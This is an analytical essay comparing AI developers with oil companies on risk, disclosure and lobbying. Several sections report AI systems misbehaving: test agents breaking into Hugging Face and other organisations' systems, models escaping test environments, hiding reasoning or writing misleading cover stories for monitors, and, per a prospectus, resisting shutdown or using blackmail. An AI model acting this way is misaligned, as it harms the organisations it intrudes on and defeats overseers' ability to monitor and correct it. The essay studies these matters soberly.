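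Racing makes the other two routes more likely, because a developer afraid of falling behind has less time to test its models. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Around that time, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. They had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR believes that help from AI accounts for much of the increase. OpenAI applied a similar measure to its own models and found only a small increase, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.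 Should they be?* (2026). An outsider with enough access can therefore measure how fast one company is moving, but it is much harder to establish how much of the race that company is responsible for.

### How likely is it?

Published views on the size of the risk differ, and some don't give a number. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the world will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Toby Ord, as mentioned earlier, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10.

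In 2026, Christiano warned of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to begin improving itself at runaway speed in 2027. Mother Jones, which quotes both, describes the six-month warning as an outlier even among people who worry about extreme AI risks, most of whom think those risks are more likely to be a few years away.

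Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for treating AI much like earlier technologies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Its two writers have spent much of their careers on environmental controversies and claim no special knowledge of AI. They regard models as powerful tools that criminals and governments may misuse, and expect the new risks to resemble old ones. They argue that every well-known incident occurred in tests meant to push models to their limits, much as test pilots do with prototype aircraft. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

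That is a fair reading of the public record, but it is only partly reassuring if Anthropic is right that the greater danger from misalignment is inside the company, where staff may be using unreleased models. The essay is more persuasive when it rejects extinction as the standard. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction through an AI-caused nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions, which would be a global catastrophe.

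Christiano, Ord and Anthropic disagree less than their estimates suggest. They were answering different questions, so a person could consistently accept all three estimates. Christiano's 50 per cent assumes that developers go as fast as they can. Ord's 10 per cent covers a century and allows for precautions. Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment as "low", but only for the models that it had by July 2026.

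### Why AI risk has no tonne of CO2

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, and total heat damage rises almost in proportion to emissions. These two facts allowed Callahan and Mankin to estimate Chevron's share of the damage. No measure of AI development, such as compute, has either property. Two developers might use the same compute to train equally capable models, but one might test its model for months while the other publishes the weights the next day. Doubling the compute might add no danger at all, or it might produce the first model able to escape its developer's control. Climate scientists also have long records of warming and heatwaves, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the frequency of such catastrophes from past cases.

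In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss of control as "nascent" at best. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

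Developers describe the danger in words instead of probabilities. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, for example, says that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. Readers can follow this argument and dispute each step, which is valuable, but they cannot add one developer's "low" to another's. If the word means 1 in 100 at one company and 1 in 10,000 at the other, the first is a hundred times more dangerous, though both publish the same rating. Safety grades from some outside groups have the same limitation, since they rank companies without giving a probability.

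### Five developers at 2 per cent each

Even if every developer published an exact probability, dividing the total among them would be difficult. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6 per cent.

If one developer closes and nothing else changes, the chance is

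1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8 per cent.

By the "but for" method, the developer that closed was responsible for about 1.8 percentage points, as was each of the other four. The five shares add up to 9.2 points, slightly less than the total, because in about 0.4 per cent of cases two or more developers would each have caused a catastrophe, so removing only one would not have prevented it.

That small discrepancy matters much less than the assumption that nothing else changes. When a developer closes, its staff, customers and rented chips become available to its rivals. If this raises the risk from each of the remaining four from 2 per cent to 2.5, the total is 1 − 0.975^4, or 9.6 per cent, the same as before the closure. Whether a company may use this as an excuse is a separate question. But a closure might also ease the competition between developers. If the remaining four slow down and their risks fall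 to 1.5 per cent each, the total drops to 5.9 per cent, and the developer that closed had been responsible for nearly twice as much danger as its own 2 per cent.

Amodei defends Anthropic by describing a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards across the industry. If that is true, closing Anthropic would make its rivals more dangerous and could raise the total danger. If Anthropic's main effect is to make everyone hurry, closing it would reduce the danger by more than its own share. Amodei can point to sacrifices, such as withholding the Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026 while the company built stronger cyber safeguards. These are evidence of restraint at Anthropic, but showing an effect on the whole industry would require evidence of what other developers did in response and whether they would have done it anyway.

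The total also changes if the five risks are correlated, as they might be if, for example, all five developers rely on a training method with the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, either every developer's system fails or none does, so the total risk is only 2 per cent, and closing one company doesn't reduce it. In a middle case, a shared flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at every developer, and each company's own faults raise its risk to 2 per cent. The total is then 5.9 per cent, or 4.9 per cent with one developer gone.

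| Assumption | Risk with five developers | Risk after one closes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, nothing else changes | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Independent risks, rivals take over the work (2.5% each) | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Independent risks, the race eases (1.5% each) | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Half of each risk comes from a shared flaw | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| All of each risk comes from a shared flaw | 2.0% | 2.0% |

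Each developer starts with the same 2 per cent in every row, but the share that the "but for" test assigns to it ranges from zero to 3.7 points. The totals are lower in the last two rows because the dangers overlap, not because any individual company is safer. A remedy aimed at one developer will therefore achieve less than one that fixes the shared flaw.

### What outsiders can trace today

Responsibility is easier to assign for events that have already happened. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models, which it had been testing, were behind the intrusion.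 The public AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July and lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model among the OpenAI systems allegedly involved.

OpenAI did not dispute its part in the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was examining every part of its process (Fortune, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In updates to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) named the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research as outside reviewers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent.

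The "but for" test gives a clear answer here, because the break-in would not have happened without OpenAI's test. It makes no difference that a rival might have run a similar test another week. There is much more disagreement about what the incident implies about a future catastrophe. Christiano thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* blames the way OpenAI trained the models and set up the test, including its decision to switch off safeguards that its commercial products have. These explanations are compatible, and both trace the break-in to OpenAI's choices.

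Hugging Face learned that the agents were OpenAI's only because OpenAI came forward, and a developer can disclose only what it has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, which nobody outside it could have done, and found nothing else as serious. The incidents at both companies happened during tests without the usual safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that the two companies' risks are independent.

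Judging a danger that has not yet caused harm requires even more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its misalignment risk was low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason weakens as models improve. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

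The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its work on how AI speeds up research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

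This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed-up. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access, and readers cannot check its conclusions against the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. *Carbon Majors* rarely faces this problem, because an oil company can publish how many barrels it produced without helping its rivals produce more.

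## What did the companies know, and what did they tell the public?

Oil companies have long published how much oil they produce, but historians have had to use old memos, minutes and research papers to piece together what the companies knew about the effects of burning it. The chief executives of AI companies publicly warn of the danger themselves, but much of the evidence stays inside their companies.

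### An oil-industry briefing and a booklet

On 29 February 1980 a task force of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, met at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio all sent people. According to the American Petroleum Institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980), a consultant named John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, told them what to expect if CO2 kept growing by about 3 per cent a year:

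- 1 °C of warming by 2005, which people would barely notice
- 2.5 °C by 2038, with major economic consequences that varied greatly by region
- 5 °C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects"

Laurmann gave the industry a serious but uncertain warning. He said that the error in climate modelling was very large and that nobody could yet estimate changes for particular regions. In his view, the case for acting immediately depended on how long a new energy source takes to spread through the market and how much weight to give to harms decades away. On the first point, he thought there might be no time to spare. His dates now look too early. The world had warmed by about 1.3 °C by 2023, and at 0.2 °C a decade it would reach only about 1.6 °C by 2038.

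Six months later the API published a booklet for the public, *Two Energy Futures*. It acknowledged that burning fossil fuels releases CO2 and that some scientists expected this to raise temperatures. It added that others were "more sanguine", and named the astronomer Carl Sagan among scientists who thought a cooling effect was counteracting the warming.

In *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, Franta traced this claim to work by Sagan and two colleagues. They had estimated that clearing forests and spreading deserts had cooled the Earth by about 1 °C over thousands of years, and might cool it by another degree by 2100. But people would have to strip or ruin nearly all of the land to cool it that much, and this would still offset only part of the warming. Sagan himself warned in his book *Cosmos*, also from 1980, that a rise of even one or two degrees could be catastrophic.

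The API also quoted a study supported by fossil-fuel companies, which concluded that knowledge at the time did not justify delaying the expansion of coal. It left out Laurmann's briefing and its own 1979 background paper, which predicted that fossil fuels would warm the planet but that natural variation would mask the warming until about 2000.

The API's booklet did mention the greenhouse effect, and it quoted a remark that some effects might become detectable before the end of the century. The science was unsettled, but an honest account of the uncertainty would have included the possibility of catastrophe and would not have used Sagan to reassure readers. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate litigation, which gives readers a reason to check his quotations against the minutes and the booklet, both of which survive.

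### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Exxon employed its own climate scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a review by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published in Science in January 2023, tested how well these scientists had predicted global warming. It covered 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. Twelve of these 104 documents contained temperature projections, 16 in all, dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside researchers.

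Supran and colleagues digitised each projection and compared it with measured temperatures from its year of publication to 2019, or to its final year if that came sooner. Their first test compared the projected and actual warming per decade, and their second compared the warming for a given change in "radiative forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. The second test is fairer to scientists who got the physics right but guessed wrong about future emissions. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was statistically compatible with zero. Because some documents gave high, low and central versions of one forecast, Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table only once.

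| Test | Passes among 16 projections | Passes among 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

A vague forecast passes such tests more easily than a precise one, so the review also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent, which means that their errors were, on average, about a third as large as the errors from assuming no warming. Eighteen academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69 per cent. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's scientists expected an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists expected 0.19 °C.

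The company's executives expressed much more doubt than its scientists. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's own 1982 projection implied that the higher level would bring an extra 1.3 °C of warming. Company scientists had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and in 1995 the IPCC announced that scientists had detected it. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role. The company had set out this approach in a 1988 internal memo, which proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

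ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who say "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", and he accused critics of recasting well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. Michigan Public (2023) noted that he gave this answer before the review came out and that the company had not addressed its specifics. Spitler also told Scientific American that Exxon's research had produced nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and public, and that the company's understanding had developed alongside that of other scientists.

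The reply is partly right. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99 per cent, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. Kemp's statement that Exxon hid its climate modelling therefore needs qualifying. But the fact that Exxon's scientists kept pace with others does not answer the charge that its executives contradicted what both groups had found. Motorists and voters were much more likely to hear a chief executive than to read a Department of Energy volume. Cities and states have since sued over the contradiction. Supran and Oreskes, who co-wrote the review, have given expert input to some of the cases, which is a reason to treat their choice of quotations with care. Their involvement matters less for the scores, because other researchers had already applied the same tests to academic models.

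### What AI executives have said

AI developers differ in what they tell the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, compiled a record of their statements up to November 2025. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two xAI co-founders signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but the institute lists nobody from Meta.

Anthropic's leaders have warned of AI's risks most regularly. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years AI could make it possible to create biological weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. By 2025 he described the transition to superhuman AI as "impressive but manageable", though OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic.

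Google's leaders have described AI's risks differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said the world must take them as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said the biggest risk could be missing out. Exxon also had specialists who were more worried than the head of the company, but Hassabis gives his warnings publicly, in newspapers.

Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2024 he put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 per cent. xAI did not discuss extreme risks in its communications. Meta's leaders were the most dismissive. Mark Zuckerberg treated deception by AI as a "longer-term theoretical" risk, although he took the danger of biological weapons seriously. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called existential fears "complete B.S."

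These positions have since shifted. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month he and Musk echoed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown. Meta has reported that its own models escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These escapes make the risk of losing control of AI harder to dismiss as theoretical.

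### Anthropic's prospectus

Statements to investors carry more weight than interviews, because a company that misleads investors can expect lawsuits. Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, has 335 pages, 93 of which list risk factors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages for its risks when it sold shares earlier that year.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes some of the details. Models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Models that help build their successors might pass on hard-to-detect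 flaws. The harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

Supran and colleagues know of no occasion on which ExxonMobil gave its investors, customers or the public a comparable warning about the carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping warming below 2 °C. Five company studies from 1982 to 2005 bear on that budget, and their range is consistent with today's best estimates. A strict limit on emissions would leave some oil in the ground and reduce the value of the companies that own it.

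The number of pages is weak evidence of candour, though. US law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares, and a long list protects the company if something on it comes true. What the pages contain and omit matters more. In the September draft, Anthropic conceded that its models' awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. But the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic gave no figure for its safety spending and wrote only that the work was "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear.

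The existential warning is brief. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, complains that the warning appears only in the passive voice and that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The company attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico's coverage. In September, Amodei had been much more specific, saying that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be six to 12 months away.

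Thezvi also points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic lists the same process among its risk factors, as a reason models might improve faster than it can evaluate them. Investors who read both passages learn that the danger comes from the plan itself as well as from accidents.

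### What outsiders still cannot see

On 24 November 2026, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

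An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might choose to go slower, even at a cost to itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that its unreleased models are hard to control.

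Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not publish the test results behind their fears, so an outsider can't tell how representative those fears are. One named researcher, who left Anthropic in September, gave some support to their account by saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, the executives' public alarm is at least consistent with what their colleagues think in private, unlike Exxon's public statements in 2000. The public lacks the details behind the alarm, such as which models misbehaved, how often and under what conditions.

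Some of that detail does become public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to mention it. Outside testers sometimes find things themselves, as when the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. But METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that even an invited reviewer may have to leave out the best evidence.

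After the Axios report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* collects his and other politicians' reactions.

### Lessons from tobacco and oil

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued before these incidents that companies should be made to disclose more. It used the histories of tobacco and energy as evidence.

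By the 1950s, tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied for a single, mildly worded warning on cigarette packets and opposed a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The facts came out through decades of litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks, because the companies that know the most will not reliably share it. They add that someone independent has to check what companies disclose, because a company can distort the evidence.

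For energy, they use the API's 1980 briefing and booklet and the study of ExxonMobil's projections. They write that the company modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that passed a test. They argue that independent risk assessments could have given policymakers the evidence to act earlier. For AI, they recommend published safety information, outside evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, and protection for whistleblowers. They also want oversight of models that developers use only internally, where the staff Axios interviewed see much of the danger.

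The energy case supports this conclusion less well than the tobacco case. Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, and those scientists were publishing. A third-party assessment in 1982 would probably have given policymakers only what they could already have learned from a university. They lacked the will to act more than they lacked a forecast, and the industry's public doubts helped to weaken that will. With AI, outsiders do lack the information, because nobody at a university can test a model that a company has not released. Compulsory disclosure would therefore add more to public knowledge about AI than it would have about oil.

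Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI developers of following the example of the tobacco or oil companies. They note that many developers have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will live up to them.

### Do warnings of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics see the warnings as a kind of manipulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings help companies avoid regulation. Tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, AI executives get the same result by talking about harms that have not happened yet.

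Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In early 2023, politicians there were working on documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril writes that none of the executives who signed the call observed it. The statement on extinction followed in May. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating its words and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they plotted in secret.

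This sequence of events is evidence that the warnings influenced politicians, but it reveals little about why executives gave them. Several facts are hard to explain if the warnings were a business strategy. Altman was writing about the danger in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, have also warned of extinction, and neither runs a frontier developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the fears a "distraction". Meta's leaders have mostly dismissed them too. If such warnings were good for the industry, the companies that profit most from AI should be spreading them.

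Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. President Donald Trump has called the concerns "a hoax". According to Newsbeast, Anthropic told investors that its public stance on safety could bring investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with employees' visas. The warnings also invite regulation, which they are supposed to prevent. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

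Kayser-Bril's suspicion has some basis, however. Altman urged senators to adopt federal licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A company risks little by asking for regulation when none is close to passing. Anthropic also emphasises safety to attract business customers, so its warnings overlap with its sales pitch. A company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds, so the best test of sincerity is how it behaves when a specific law would bind it.

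In April 2026, Kayser-Bril claimed that the warnings owe more to *The Terminator* than to facts. That claim became harder to defend three months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Does a warning lessen the blame?

ExxonMobil published much of its detailed science while its executives disputed the conclusion. The AI developers that warn of extinction publicise their conclusion but withhold many of the details, so they are much less culpable for deceit. Their warnings have also done some good by alerting legislators and scientists to the danger, which allows them to respond.

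A company that has warned of catastrophe can't later plead ignorance. If it goes ahead without a good justification, it is reckless. The warning excuses the company only to the extent that the people warned can avoid the danger. A smoker who reads the label can quit, and an investor who reads 93 pages of risk factors can decide not to invest. But individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A global catastrophe would also harm people who had never bought a share or used a chatbot.

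Blame for recklessness depends on what a company's leaders knew, and an internal test result can prove that as well as a speech can. If Meta's leaders had the same evidence as Anthropic's, keeping quiet about it would not make them any less reckless, and it would leave the public worse informed. If they sincerely believe that the danger is remote, their blame depends on whether they took enough care in reaching that view.

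What a company does after it gives the warning therefore matters a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that had performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A company that believed its own warnings would act this way. But developers have also continued to release more powerful models. The researcher who left Anthropic attributed this to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Commercial pressure is a poor excuse for endangering other people. Fear of competitors might be a better one, but only if the company's restraint would leave the world in more danger, and a warning about AI is not evidence that it would.

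## How do the two industries use money to influence regulation?

A company can oppose a proposed law by paying lobbyists, buying advertisements, or helping to defeat the politicians who wrote it. Oil companies have done this for decades. AI developers began spending on politics only recently, and a good deal of their money has gone to politicians who want stricter rules. The purpose of the spending therefore matters as much as the amount when judging whether both industries resist regulation.

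### What US lobbying reports count

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report every three months what it spent trying to influence Congress and senior federal officials. The total includes fees to outside lobbying firms. The company must also list the subjects it lobbied on, but it doesn't have to say how much it spent on each or whether it supported or opposed a particular bill.

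This total leaves out much political spending. For example, an oil company's advertisements asking viewers to call their senators do not count as lobbying under the act, and neither do its donations to a think tank that publishes sympathetic research. Trade associations, such as the American Petroleum Institute, file their own reports and do not have to say how much each member paid. Election spending is reported separately to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, must disclose their donors to the FEC, but some of those donors are nonprofits that keep their own donors secret.

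Companies can also choose between two definitions of lobbying. The act's definition covers only federal lobbying. The tax code's definition adds state lobbying and appeals to the public about legislation, but leaves out contacts with executive branch officials below the most senior level. A company that spent $1 million lobbying Congress, $600,000 lobbying state legislatures and $400,000 lobbying assistant secretaries at the Commerce Department would report $1.4 million under the act's definition and $1.6 million under the tax code's.

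In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. According to Infobae, Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the Lobbying Disclosure Act's. The figures therefore don't show whether Nvidia or Anthropic spent more.

Watchdogs also count lobbying spending differently. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million, although their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Each company reports one total under the method it chose, so the two accounting methods can't explain the gap, although Infobae says they do. POGO may have added the separate reports of outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies' totals should already include.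 Something similar may explain why Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google.

### Oil, gas and coal

From January 2023 to November 2024, oil, gas and coal interests spent $243 million lobbying Congress, $96 million supporting Donald Trump's campaign and allied committees, and nearly $80 million on advertising, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Climate Power. After the election, in the first half of 2025, the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its executive chairman, Kelcy Warren, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to the super PAC's FEC filings.

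That July, Trump signed a tax and spending law that postponed a federal charge on methane leaks until 2034. The oil industry had wanted the delay, but many Republicans had also opposed the charge since Congress created it in 2022, so the donations may have rewarded politicians for views they already held.

In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle used lobbying reports from 2000 to 2016 to estimate how much organisations spent on lobbying Congress about climate change. The total was more than $2 billion, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, at over $500 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies at about $370 million. Industries that produce or burn fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy companies by roughly ten to one. Climate's share of all lobbying spending rose to about 9 per cent in 2009, when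 Congress came closest to passing a major climate law, and then fell.

Brulle's figures show which organisations spent money, but not whether they supported or opposed climate policy. Some utilities with many nuclear plants, for example, stood to gain from a price on carbon and lobbied for one. The ten-to-one spending ratio therefore doesn't measure how spending was divided between opponents and supporters of climate policy.

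### What lobbying did to a climate bill

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse-gas emissions and allowed companies to trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Organisations spent more than $700 million on lobbying over the bill. Meng and Rode made their estimate in four steps.

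1. They took the bill's changing chances from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would adopt a cap-and-trade system. A contract that pays $1 if it does, and sells for 50 cents, implies a chance of about 50 per cent.

2. They compared those chances with share prices to estimate what each listed company stood to gain or lose. Suppose the chance of passage rises by 10 percentage points, and one company's shares fall by 0.2 per cent more than the market would explain. Investors are then acting as if the law would cost that company about 2 per cent of its value. A single day could be a coincidence, so the estimate uses many days of trading.

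3. They matched each company's expected gain or loss with what it spent on lobbying. Companies with a lot at stake in either direction spent more than companies that the bill would hardly affect.

4. They put these results into a model of a political contest, in which both sides spend money to change the chance of passage, and asked what would have happened if nobody had lobbied.

Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Overall, lobbying on both sides cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 per cent to 42 per cent. Meng and Rode estimated that this drop added $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

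The second step is clever because it shows which side a company was on without relying on what the company said. The last step is the weakest because nobody observed a Congress without lobbyists, so the 55 per cent depends on the model. Share prices also can't be used to classify private companies, such as Koch Industries, a large oil refiner. Even on these estimates, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing without any lobbying. It needed 60 votes in the Senate during a deep recession. Lobbying probably reduced the bill's chances, but the study doesn't show that lobbying caused its defeat, still less that oil companies alone did.

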